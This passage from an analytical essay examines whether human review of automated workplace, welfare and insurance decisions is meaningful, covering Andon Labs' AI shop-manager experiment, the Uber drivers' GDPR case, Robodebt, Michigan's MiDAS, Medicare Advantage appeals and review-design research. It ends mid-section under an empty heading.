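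The test works best when the proposal does not originate with the reviewer. At Andon Market, the same company prompted the proposal and then reviewed it, so agreement between the two is even weaker evidence than usual. This could become a common problem with language models because, unlike risk scores, they respond to argument. A manager who wants to dismiss someone could keep adding reasons until the model recommends dismissal, then cite the recommendation as an independent opinion. The manager would be shifting blame for their own choice onto the software, which is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone. Gilman (2025), in a Fortune article about managers who ask AI whether to fire people, quotes a warning that companies without training and clear guidelines risk unfair decisions.

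Andon Labs also replayed the scenario with seven models, three times each. TechFeed reports that four of them recommended dismissal every time and that one, GPT-5.6 Terra, never did. The more capable models chose dismissal more consistently. GPT-4o, an older model that the lab tested later, chose it in only 20% of runs. So the worker's job may have depended on which model the lab used. Stan reports that it was Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8.

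Three runs per model is a small sample, and comparing models does not isolate the effect of the prompts. To measure that effect, the lab could give every model the same attendance record, ask half simply to review it and ask the other half about the worker's fit. It could also vary whether anyone mentions earlier warnings.

In the search for a replacement, Luna wanted to hire an applicant who, as Barmann notes, had missed the first scheduled interview. All 21 replays also recommended hiring this person. When Andon Labs reminded the models of the dismissed worker's conduct, 18 of the 21 runs switched to checking references first. Luna couldn't reach any of the referees, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring, as did 17 of the 21 replays. The lab then required at least one successful reference check, and the applicant did not get the job. The counterfactual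 test gives a clear answer here, because a human rule changed the outcome Luna had proposed.

All of this information comes from the company that designed the experiment, chose what to publish and benefits from the publicity. Nobody seems to dispute that the dismissed worker had been late, and a co-worker told Pirate Wires that the worker had been unreliable. A worker disputing a dismissal would need more evidence than the employer's blog post.

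### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Drivers for Uber and Ola had to go to court to learn how the companies had made decisions about them. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European base, with support from a British drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. They argued that their dismissals were automated, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR.

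Uber replied that its software only detected signs of fraud. It said specialists in Kraków then investigated and could deactivate a driver only if two of them agreed. In 2021 a district court accepted this description and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding in April 2023. Uber had not made clear what the employees in Kraków had contributed, or what qualifications and knowledge they had. On the evidence before it, the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic.

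The court decided that Uber, which held the records and employed the reviewers, had failed to show that they did enough. It didn't establish what they did with each file. Placing the burden of proof on the company is fair, because a driver can't prove that a stranger in another country didn't read the file. It also means that a company could lose if it reviews cases carefully but keeps no record of doing so.

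How well the rule about two employees protects against mistakes depends on what each of them looks at. Suppose a reviewer who receives a false fraud signal wrongly confirms it 20% of the time. If two reviewers investigate independently, both will wrongly confirm it only 4% of the time. If they read the same screen and make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 20% and the second reviewer adds no protection.

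The ruling on Ola, another ride-hailing company, covered an earlier stage of the process. Ola gave drivers a fraud probability score and an earnings profile, and the court treated its use of them as automated decision-making that the company had to explain. A driver with a high fraud score can lose work without anyone formally penalising him, so there may be no signed decision to contest. Both companies said that fuller disclosure would expose trade secrets or help fraudsters, but the court did not accept this as a reason to deny drivers a meaningful explanation.

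### Meta's layoffs and the burden of proof

By contrast, workers challenging layoffs at Meta in 2026 asked a judge to block their terminations, and the judge declined because the workers could not show what had happened inside the company.

A judge can refuse to block a termination without finding that people made the decision. In American courts, someone who wants a judge to stop an action before trial generally has to show that the claim is likely to succeed before the other side has handed over most of its documents. A worker who suspects that software selected her needs those documents to prove it. The judge may have had little choice, but at this stage an employer that reveals nothing is better placed than one that publishes its logs, as Andon Labs partly did.

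Some claims don't require proof of who decided. *From Hire to Fire*, an article in a University of Miami law review, describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a man over forty applied for more than a hundred jobs through systems run by the software company Workday and got none of them. A court let the case proceed as a nationwide collective action on a theory of *disparate impact*, the claim that a practice disadvantages a protected group, such as older applicants. A pattern across thousands of rejections can support that claim even if nobody knows whether a recruiter looked at any one application. The theory helps much less when an employer wrongly accuses a single worker of misconduct, because her complaint is about the facts of her own case.

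### California's second attempt at a law

California first tried to regulate such decisions in 2025 with SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses" Act. Fortune (2025) reported that the bill would require human oversight when employers promote, demote, discipline or fire workers, and would protect workers' personal information. The legislature passed a version of the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October.

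Newsom agreed that automated systems could harm workers but objected that the bill did not target specific misuses. It would have made businesses send notices about even harmless tools, and he considered its restrictions on using these systems too broad. He also pointed to new state privacy regulations that already covered some of the same issues. Employers had made similar complaints, saying that the definition of an automated system could include ordinary scheduling and performance software, that the notices would burden small firms, and that the penalties would encourage lawsuits over paperwork.

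The objection about breadth has some force. A worker who receives a notice for every rota and timesheet program will probably stop reading them, and may miss the one about a tool that can lead to her dismissal. The objection is weaker against the duty to have a person check a dismissal, because that duty arises only when an employer is about to dismiss someone.

Newsom signed a successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers in California may not rely solely on an automated system for the disciplinary and dismissal decisions that the law covers. If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the result with other evidence. The employer must also notify the worker and faces penalties for violations.

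The duty to corroborate is the most useful part of the law for proving who decided, because a reviewer who corroborates obtains evidence a court can examine, such as door records or a supervisor's statement. At Andon Market, corroboration would have meant checking the 17 late arrivals against a source other than Luna's log, which contained only six of them.

A reviewer told to corroborate a proposal may look only for evidence that supports it. Door records would confirm that a worker arrived at 10:20 for a 10:00 shift, but not that her manager had told her to come in late because of a medical appointment. Unless the reviewer also asks the worker for her explanation, they could approve an unfair dismissal based on an accurate record.

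Corroboration also does little to settle how severe a penalty should be. At Andon Market, the facts about lateness were the same when Luna proposed a warning as when it proposed dismissal. A reviewer could have confirmed every late arrival and still had no reason to prefer one penalty over the other. Even when "other evidence" confirms the facts, somebody has to weigh the worker's conduct to choose the penalty.

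An employer may also deny that it relied primarily on the system, saying that the manager had already formed a view and used the model as a second opinion. The prompts would then be important evidence. If the manager asked an open question and adopted the answer, her view probably came from the model. If she kept challenging the model's answers until they matched her view, she can hardly claim to have deferred to it. An employer therefore has a reason to keep the whole exchange if it would help defend the decision, but to keep only the final recommendation if the rest would be damaging.

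### Europe's rule for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, sets a stricter rule for people who find work through apps. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

Like the EU AI Act, the directive requires overseers to have competence, training and authority. It also requires platforms to provide enough overseers, and forbids platforms from dismissing or disciplining them for overriding an automated decision. Most of the laws described earlier lack that last protection.

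The directive also makes decisions easier to challenge. A platform must give a worker written reasons when it suspends or closes an account, no later than the day the decision takes effect. It must disclose its use of systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, so it can't avoid disclosure by calling its software advisory. National courts must be able to order a platform to hand over relevant evidence it controls, including confidential information if necessary. Uber's drivers had to rely on general rights of access to personal data to get anything comparable.

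A directive takes effect through national laws, and a worker usually can't enforce it directly against a private company. Workers in a country that missed the deadline may therefore still have to rely on the GDPR, as the drivers did. The directive also doesn't cover ordinary employers, such as a warehouse that dismisses a permanent employee based on a model's output, unless they organise work through a digital platform.

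### From an AI-writing flag to a misconduct finding

Universities used software to look for misconduct long before they had to worry about language models. Older programs compare an essay with existing texts and show the passages that match, so a lecturer can open the source and judge whether the student copied it. Software that detects AI writing estimates from patterns in the wording how likely it is that a model wrote each part of the text, and has no source for the lecturer to check.

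The best-known such tool comes from Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities already used. Its report gives a percentage that is easy to misread. A result of 84% means that the software attributes 84% of the text to AI, not that there is an 84% chance that the student cheated.

In October 2025, the Australian broadcaster ABC published an investigation into how Australian Catholic University handled alleged academic misconduct. The university had recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. When detection software flagged an essay, staff could refer the student for investigation. Investigators then asked some students for handwritten notes, drafts and internet search histories. The university could withhold a result while it considered the case. It took about six months to clear one nursing student, whose transcript showed a withheld result while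 she was applying for graduate jobs.

An institution that accuses someone of misconduct normally has to prove it. But in these cases, the students accused by the university had to produce most of the evidence. A student who wrote straight into one file and kept no notes had little evidence to offer, even if she had written every word herself.

The university told ABC that the number of cases was substantially overstated. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's report was the only evidence. If so, its staff were not simply approving what the software flagged. But the figure doesn't show that the students in the other three-quarters of referrals were guilty, and dismissing a case after months of investigation doesn't undo the harm of the delay.

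A rule against relying on the report alone can also be met with corroboration that adds little. Suppose an investigator asks a flagged student for drafts and she has none. The file now contains two pieces of evidence, the report and the missing drafts. But the investigator asked for drafts only because of the flag, and many honest students in the same class might not have had any either.

The value of drafts as evidence depends on how many guilty and innocent students lack them. Suppose AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 essays, and the software flags 80% of those and, by mistake, 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 800 essays by AI and 90 by honest students, so about one accusation in ten is false. If 90% of the flagged cheats and 30% of the flagged honest students have no drafts, investigators are left with 720 guilty students and 27 innocent ones, whom this evidence can't tell apart. Asking for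 drafts reduces the share of innocent students in the group from about 10% to about 4%, but only by clearing students who happened to keep their drafts.

Small changes in the error rate greatly change how many honest students are flagged. If the software wrongly flags 4% of honest essays, 360 of the students it flags are honest, nearly a third of the total. Turnitin claimed a false-positive rate below 1% when it launched its detector in 2023. Vanderbilt University, in Tennessee, calculated that even a 1% rate would have meant about 750 false flags among the 75,000 papers it had submitted to Turnitin in 2022. It switched the detector off in August 2023.

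A lecturer usually can't check the flag by rereading the essay, because the software gives no reason she can test. She can question the student about the essay's argument, sources and choices, which produces evidence that doesn't depend on the software or on whether the student kept drafts. Interviews can also mislead, since a nervous student may explain honest work badly and a prepared one may give a good account of work a model wrote. At half an hour each, 6,000 interviews would take 3,000 hours. Australian Catholic University stopped using the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective.

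## Whether a right of appeal can replace review before the decision

An institution without enough staff time to review every case carefully could let its software decide and give people a right to appeal. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 adverse decisions a year and has 1,000 hours of staff time to check them. If it checks them all beforehand, each gets six minutes. If it instead reviews only appeals, and one person in ten appeals, each appeal gets an hour.

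People who appeal can also supply facts that no reviewer would have found in the file, such as the pay dates that explained Martin's figures in Michigan. And an agency may lose very little by dropping review before the decision. When a Cigna doctor spent 1.2 seconds signing the refusal of a patient's claim, the patient would have lost nothing if the insurer had skipped that step and considered an appeal properly.

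A right of appeal can replace earlier review only if the person learns of the decision, understands it well enough to answer it, and has the time and can get the evidence to appeal. She must also not suffer lasting harm while she waits, and the appeal must reach someone who examines the case afresh. Leaving aside harm during the wait, if 80% of the remaining wrongly penalised people met each of the other four conditions in turn, only 41% would have the error corrected.

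The cost of appealing deters people most when the error is small. A claimant with a wrongful debt of $300 and a 70% chance of winning gains $210 on average by appealing. If the appeal costs her two days' wages, she may be better off paying the debt. An official who makes such a mistake once does limited damage, but software can repeat it thousands of times without prompting many appeals.

### How averaging created false debts in Australia

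Robodebt began as a pilot in early 2015. Australians on welfare benefits reported their earnings for each fortnight, while their tax records showed a yearly total. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, the scheme spread many people's annual income evenly over the year and based their debts on the difference between that average and the earnings they had reported while on benefits.

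Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work to study and claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Under simplified rules, the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight on the benefit | Using her actual income | Using her average income |
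|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $150 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | $600 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |
| **Apparent debt over 13 fortnights** | **$0** | **$5,850** |

Her tax record and her fortnightly reports are both accurate. The debt comes entirely from the assumption that she earned the same amount all year. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady pay, so the method could pass a test on a few simple cases. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the method for the royal commission on Robodebt, points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that it suited students especially badly, because the tax and academic years don't coincide.

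To disprove the debt, the student would need payslips showing which fortnights she worked, possibly from an employer she left years ago. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended restoring a six-year limit on recovering such debts. It also asked the government to take account of legal aid and community legal centres' work on Robodebt when considering their funding. Both would make it easier to contest a debt.

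The commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the legal rules for calculating income, according to a summary by APRA (2024), an Australian financial regulator. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". The government that set up the commission counts more than 500,000 victims (Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Canberra Daily's *Revealed* links the scheme to a number of suicides, which later refunds could not undo.

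### Why successful appeals did not stop Robodebt

Some people contested their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could look at a case afresh. Numerous first-level tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued until 2019.

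For those claimants, the right of appeal worked. But a tribunal decision that cancels one person's debt doesn't stop the agency from using the same method on the next person. So where software applies one rule to everybody, appeal can replace review before the decision only if the agency also finds out why it lost and corrects the other cases with the same error.

The scheme ended through litigation that challenged its method. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income, and late that year the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, including the debts of people who had never appealed.

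Several of the commission's recommendations address these failures. It said that when the government automates decisions, it should give people a clear route to review, explain the process in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules. Staff should not recover a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows them to. The commission also recommended that officials identify tribunal decisions with wider legal significance and bring them to senior managers, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level rulings.

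The Australian government accepted all 56 recommendations in full or in principle, according to Services Australia, the agency that administers benefits. Acceptance in principle is a weaker commitment than a change in the law. The government also released a sealed chapter nearly two and a half years after the report. By then, investigators had completed the inquiries that the chapter recommended into individuals.

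### MiDAS and the claimants who did not reply

Michigan's MiDAS system gave people accused of unemployment fraud several chances to object. The program was simple, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence." When an employer's wage records didn't match a claim, MiDAS automatically sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post. If she didn't reply, or chose certain multiple-choice answers, the software found fraud.

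She then had 30 days to ask the agency to reconsider. After that she could go to an administrative law judge, request a rehearing, appeal to a state commission and finally go to court. But these stages were useful only to someone who knew about the accusation.

According to the allegations summarised in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency sent its messages to an online benefits account that Teddy Broe no longer used because his benefits had ended. It ruled against him in July 2014 and demanded more than $8,000 in penalties and interest. When he appealed in April 2015, the agency at first rejected the appeal as late, and it seized his tax refunds in May. It decided in his favour that November and later returned the money.

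Grant Bauserman protested on time and still lost money while he waited. In December 2014 the agency told him he owed $19,910. His protest went to the state's hearing office, which sent it back to the agency. In June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. It declared its findings void in September, three weeks after he sued, and later repaid him.

The accusations could also be hard to answer. The plaintiffs alleged that the questionnaires did not explain why the agency suspected them. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the state auditor told the agency to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud.

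A federal appeals court took a more favourable view of the procedure in 2023, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), a case about four other claimants. Each had received a questionnaire and notices explaining how to appeal, and the state took money or denied new benefits only months or years later. The court held that two agency supervisors were immune from the claims because no clearly established law forbade this procedure, but it did not decide whether the procedure was constitutional.

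The judges distinguished the case from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials could stop welfare payments. The four claimants had already received their benefits, so they could appeal before losing anything. If a penalty takes effect only after the appeal, an appeal can serve much the same purpose as prior review. The remaining difference is that an appeal depends on the claimant to act. Under MiDAS, a penalty became final if she did nothing, even if she had never seen the notice.

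### What Michigan found when it checked unappealed cases

Few people accused by MiDAS appealed, but the state later re-examined the uncontested penalties. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a first review of 22,427 cases decided by computer alone found 93% of them wrong. The final results cover penalties against 49,910 people (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

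| How the agency had found fraud | Unappealed cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 43,928 findings in total. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the same period. Even if all those appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected only about a tenth of the wrong findings.

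In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to deceive anyone. The figures therefore measure how often the agency could not support an accusation of fraud. They are the right measure for judging fraud penalties, but they would overstate how many people owed nothing.

The cases that an investigator handled support part of the argument for appeal, because 44% of those findings were wrong despite human involvement before the penalty. The error rate was lower than in cases no investigator handled, but this doesn't prove that investigators helped, because the agency did not choose at random which cases to refer to them.

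The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report on these staff-handled cases, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains many of the errors. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a three-month quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over a year. Someone who worked for six weeks and then lost her job would therefore seem to have earned wages in every week she claimed benefits. Even a careful investigator using that method would have reached the wrong result.

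The agency reversed those cases unless the employer supplied weekly wage figures, which employers often failed to do, so some claimants who had hidden earnings may have benefited. In another 15% of reversals, staff contacted the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the relevant information had arrived after the decision and nobody had considered it.

Pressure from outside the appeal system exposed these errors. FOX 17 ran a series of reports on the accusations, claimants sued, and the state auditor examined the software. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, requested the review that produced the 93% figure. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that he then called for a review of all the computer-decided cases.

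The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015 and later began refunding $20.8 million. Its 2017 settlement dealt with notices and collection during appeals, but collection became a problem again after the pandemic. According to Michigan Public (2022), a judge ordered the state to stop taking money from anyone still disputing an alleged overpayment.

Since July 2026, Michigan law has let claimants combine some appeals into one hearing and apply more often to have repayment waived, according to The Alpena News' *What you need to know about changes to unemployment law* (2026). On 9 November the agency replaced its computer system with MiUI. Briscoe (2026), in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, reports that officials want to automate standard procedures so that staff can give complex claims more attention. Whether this protects claimants better will depend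 partly on which claims the agency treats as standard.

### What Medicare Advantage appeals leave unknown

In 2024, private Medicare plans wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests for prior authorization, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, leaving about 3.6 million unchallenged. Insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials, which works out to about 380,000, or 9.3% of all denials.

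The largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). This figure covers only non-urgent requests and leaves out smaller insurers, so the apparent fall from 80.7% in 2024 may not be real. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so 2024 is the latest year for which both the appeal rate (9.3%) and the overturn rate are available.

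People who appeal are not a random sample, so their results don't show that about 80% of all the denials were wrong. Doctors may contest only their strongest cases, in which case the unappealed denials would contain fewer errors. Or the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, which could leave many strong cases unpursued.

A reversal on appeal also does not always mean that the insurer made a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. The insurer would then have been right to refuse on the file it had, even though the patient was entitled to the treatment.

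The reversal rate may also depend on who might examine the case next. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this may encourage insurers to look more closely at appeals. Insurers in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and in the Affordable Care Act marketplace face no such automatic review. In 2025, Medicaid insurers overturned 47% of appealed denials and marketplace insurers overturned 43%. The three markets cover different patients and treatments, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of independent review.

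The missing information can be expressed in a formula. If $a$ is the share of denials that people appeal, $r$ the share of those that are wrong and $u$ the share of unappealed denials that are wrong, the overall error rate is

$$e = ar + (1-a)u$$

Even if every reversal corrected an error and every upheld denial was right, the figures for 2024 would give only $e = 0.093 + 0.885u$, where $e$ is the share of all denials that were wrong and $u$ is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The error rate could be anywhere from 9.3%, if no unappealed denial was wrong, to 97.8%, if all of them were. More data on appeals would not narrow that range.

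A random audit would help estimate how often unappealed denials are wrong. Independent clinicians could re-examine 400 such denials, asking the patients' doctors for any missing records, because an auditor who reads only the original file may repeat the original mistake. For each case, they would record whether the insurer had applied the rules correctly to the file it had, and whether the patient was entitled to the treatment.

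Suppose the auditors found that 60 of the 400 patients, or 15%, had been entitled to treatment. That would mean about 540,000 wrongful refusals among all unappealed denials, with a margin of error from roughly 420,000 to 670,000, and appeals would have corrected only about 41% of all wrongful refusals. If the auditors found just eight such patients, the estimate would fall to about 73,000 and appeals would have corrected about 84%, even though the published appeal figures would be the same in both cases.

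### When an appeal might be enough

American constitutional law does not always require a hearing before the government acts. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed officials to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. Under its test, courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the likely value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. An agency cannot estimate the risk of error properly if it knows only how its appeals turned out.

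Relying on appeal is easiest to justify for small penalties that the agency can fully reverse and does not collect until an appeal is over. A parking fine might qualify if the notice reliably reaches the driver. A refusal of urgent treatment would not, because the patient may get worse while waiting. Under WISeR, nobody can appeal until after the treatment. An agency could also automate only approvals, so that fewer people would need to appeal.

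Relying on appeals also means that only people who ask for human review get it, and people with a lawyer, a persistent doctor or spare time are more likely to ask. An agency could partly offset this by reserving some staff time for decisions that nobody appealed. With 1,000 staff hours and 1,000 appeals, it could spend 48 minutes on each appeal and use the remaining 200 hours to re-examine 200 randomly chosen unappealed decisions for an hour each.

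## Design features that keep the decision with a person

An appeal helps only the people who make one, so most people facing a penalty depend on the review that comes before it. The EDPS argues that institutions can make this review real, but that adding a person to the process is not enough. It adopts four conditions from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues: reviewers need a way to change the outcome, enough information to judge it, the freedom to act on their judgement, and a genuine intention to protect the people affected. The EDPS expects the organisation, not each reviewer, to create these conditions.

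Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, has put similar conditions into draft guidance. According to its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer needs the power to change a decision in time, and should also understand the system's logic and limits and take account of the relevant data. The reviewer should do this for every decision, because any that a spot check misses are still solely automated. The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft until 29 May. The Dutch regulator published guidelines with the same aim in July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

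EPIC, an American privacy group, objected that the ICO's approach leaves a loophole. If the rules apply only where meaningful human involvement is missing, an organisation can avoid them by having someone press a button while the software makes the real decisions. The ICO's conditions would close this loophole if organisations met them. Whether they do depends on how they design the reviewer's work and whether anyone checks it.

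### Judging before the proposal appears

An agency can have the reviewer read the file and record a provisional decision before the software shows her the model's proposal. She then has a view of her own to compare with the proposal, and can still change her mind. The agency also gets a record of how far the proposal moved her, which researchers call the *weight of advice*:

$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

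Here $I$ is her initial judgement, $A$ is the model's proposal and $F$ is her final decision. If she first chooses a two-week suspension of benefits, the model proposes ten weeks and she settles on six, $w$ is 0.5. A high $w$ isn't necessarily bad, since the model may be right.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite research in which people moved an average of about 30% of the way towards outside advice. General practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI system moved about 54% of the way. In their own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. The advice made them more accurate overall, but they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. The AI system's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's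 own earlier estimate did. Because of the two-week gap, the experiment measured the influence of a proposal but did not test whether committing to an answer just beforehand would weaken it.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people online which ingredient of a pictured meal they would replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI system made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. Each of these three requirements is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts quick judgement.

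| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing functions, which made people decide first, wait for the AI system's suggestion, or click to see it, recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy that people lost when the system misled them. Deciding first was not detectably better than the other two.

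Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that the forcing functions also made people less accurate when the system was right. If the system was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages suggest that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. An agency that considers a wrongful penalty much worse than a missed one could still accept that trade-off. But the participants were choosing meal ingredients for a small payment, which is very different from deciding whether to penalise someone.

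The benefit also depended on the participant. When the AI system was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2% to 11% on a stricter measure that also required choosing the best substitute. Other people went from 3% to 6%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Participants also tended to do worse with the designs they trusted and liked more, so an agency that chose its software based on reviewers' preferences could end up with the more misleading version.

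Deciding first can also make people stubborn. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI advice in conversation, cites research in which people discounted advice that was far from their first judgement and more readily accepted advice that fitted their beliefs. A caseworker who has already recorded "fraud" might dismiss a correct proposal to drop the case. But clinicians in another study moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they had strongly disagreed with it.

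### Prompts that force reflection

Forcing functions come from medicine and aviation. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a requirement to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first. A benefits agency could require the reviewer to write down one innocent explanation for a mismatch in someone's earnings before approving a penalty.

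*Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give to language models, cites research suggesting that such forcing functions may worsen automation bias in some settings. It also links them to "alert fatigue" among physicians.

Teaching people to pause has had mixed results even without AI. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors on written cases after training in common mental errors. In another study, training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors. Prompts are easy enough to try, but an agency shouldn't rely on them as its main protection.

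### Evidence without a recommendation

Software can present facts without recommending what to do about them. For example, it could show a manager that a worker clocked in after 10:00 on six days without suggesting a final warning.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* provides good laboratory evidence for having AI describe a case rather than recommend an action. In the experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, the participants showed no bias. When a biased system recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system only attached a descriptive flag to the case, their decisions remained unbiased.

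The way software frames its advice can limit the harm a biased model does, even if nobody has corrected the bias. But a flag that doesn't sway people when it is biased may not help them much when it is accurate.

A language model can also search a long file without proposing an outcome. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. They used a language model to find the case notes relevant to each family's agreed goals, such as a parent learning to control his anger. The tools could identify progress and gaps in the work, but they missed developments that took a social worker's judgement to recognise, which is where caseworkers would most want help. The study did not test whether caseworkers made better decisions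 with the tools.

Choosing which evidence to show can also influence the decision. A summary that lists six late arrivals and omits the supervisor's email excusing four of them may be as persuasive as a recommendation, so the reviewer needs access to the whole file. If reviewers receive only files that the model has flagged for a penalty, they know the model's recommendation before they start reading. An agency could hide which files were flagged by mixing in others, but it would then have to review people it has no reason to suspect.

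### Explanations that reviewers can check

An explanation can make a bad proposal more convincing, even though it is meant to help a reviewer notice bad reasoning. In an experiment described earlier, clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

A 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited by the EDPS, however, suggests that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias by making people engage more critically. One plausible test of a good explanation is whether checking it takes less work than judging the case from scratch. A manager can check "She was late on 4 March, see the clock record" by looking at one record, but to check "Her conduct shows a pattern of disregard for colleagues", the manager would have to examine all the conduct behind the claim.

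In the experiments for *Who Does What?*, language models wrote explanations of similar quality for opposite decisions, often with the same or similar text. A well-argued case for dismissal is therefore weak evidence that dismissal is right, because the model might have argued just as well for a warning. The paper also cites Steyvers and colleagues, who found that explanations led people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers were.

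Some researchers have tried to reduce reliance on AI by giving people less of the answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools that warn people about manipulative chatbots, cites two examples. De Jong and colleagues (2025) reduced overreliance with partial explanations, and Danry and colleagues (2023) found that people judged logic more accurately when the AI system framed its explanation as a question. In an attendance case, a system could show the manager the question "Did anyone change the employee's start time that week?" instead of stating that the employee broke the rule. This would prompt the manager to check the rota rather than simply accept a conclusion. Neither experiment involved disciplinary or benefits decisions, so an agency would have to test such questions on its own cases.

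### Time and caseload

A reviewer with 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. At 250 words a minute, she could read about 300 words, roughly one page, with no time left to think, look anything up or take a break. At six minutes each, she could review 80 cases, so the agency would need five reviewers for all 400.

She could also divide her time unevenly. If she spent 20 seconds on each of the 320 cases that looked simplest, she would have four minutes and 40 seconds for each of the other 80. Swedish breast screening similarly sends most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. But in this example all 400 people face a penalty, and 320 of them would get only 20 seconds of anyone's attention. The ICO asks employers to ensure meaningful human involvement in the decision about every candidate, and the same reasoning would rule out dividing her time this way.

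Experiments give some support for allowing reviewers more time. The pathology experts judged half of the images under a time limit. When rushed, they relied more on the AI system and made larger mistakes, though they did not abandon correct answers more often. Rosbach and colleagues add that earlier research is inconsistent, with some studies finding that people relied less on automation under time pressure. The field evidence is clearer in extreme cases such as Cigna, where medical claims received an average of 1.2 seconds each, too little time for anyone to review them.

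No experiment has shown that six minutes is enough. That may be enough for a small penalty based on three documents, but a dismissal takes longer because the reviewer should at least hear from the worker. Extra time doesn't help a reviewer who receives only a score, and she may lose it if her manager rewards speed.

### Freedom to refuse

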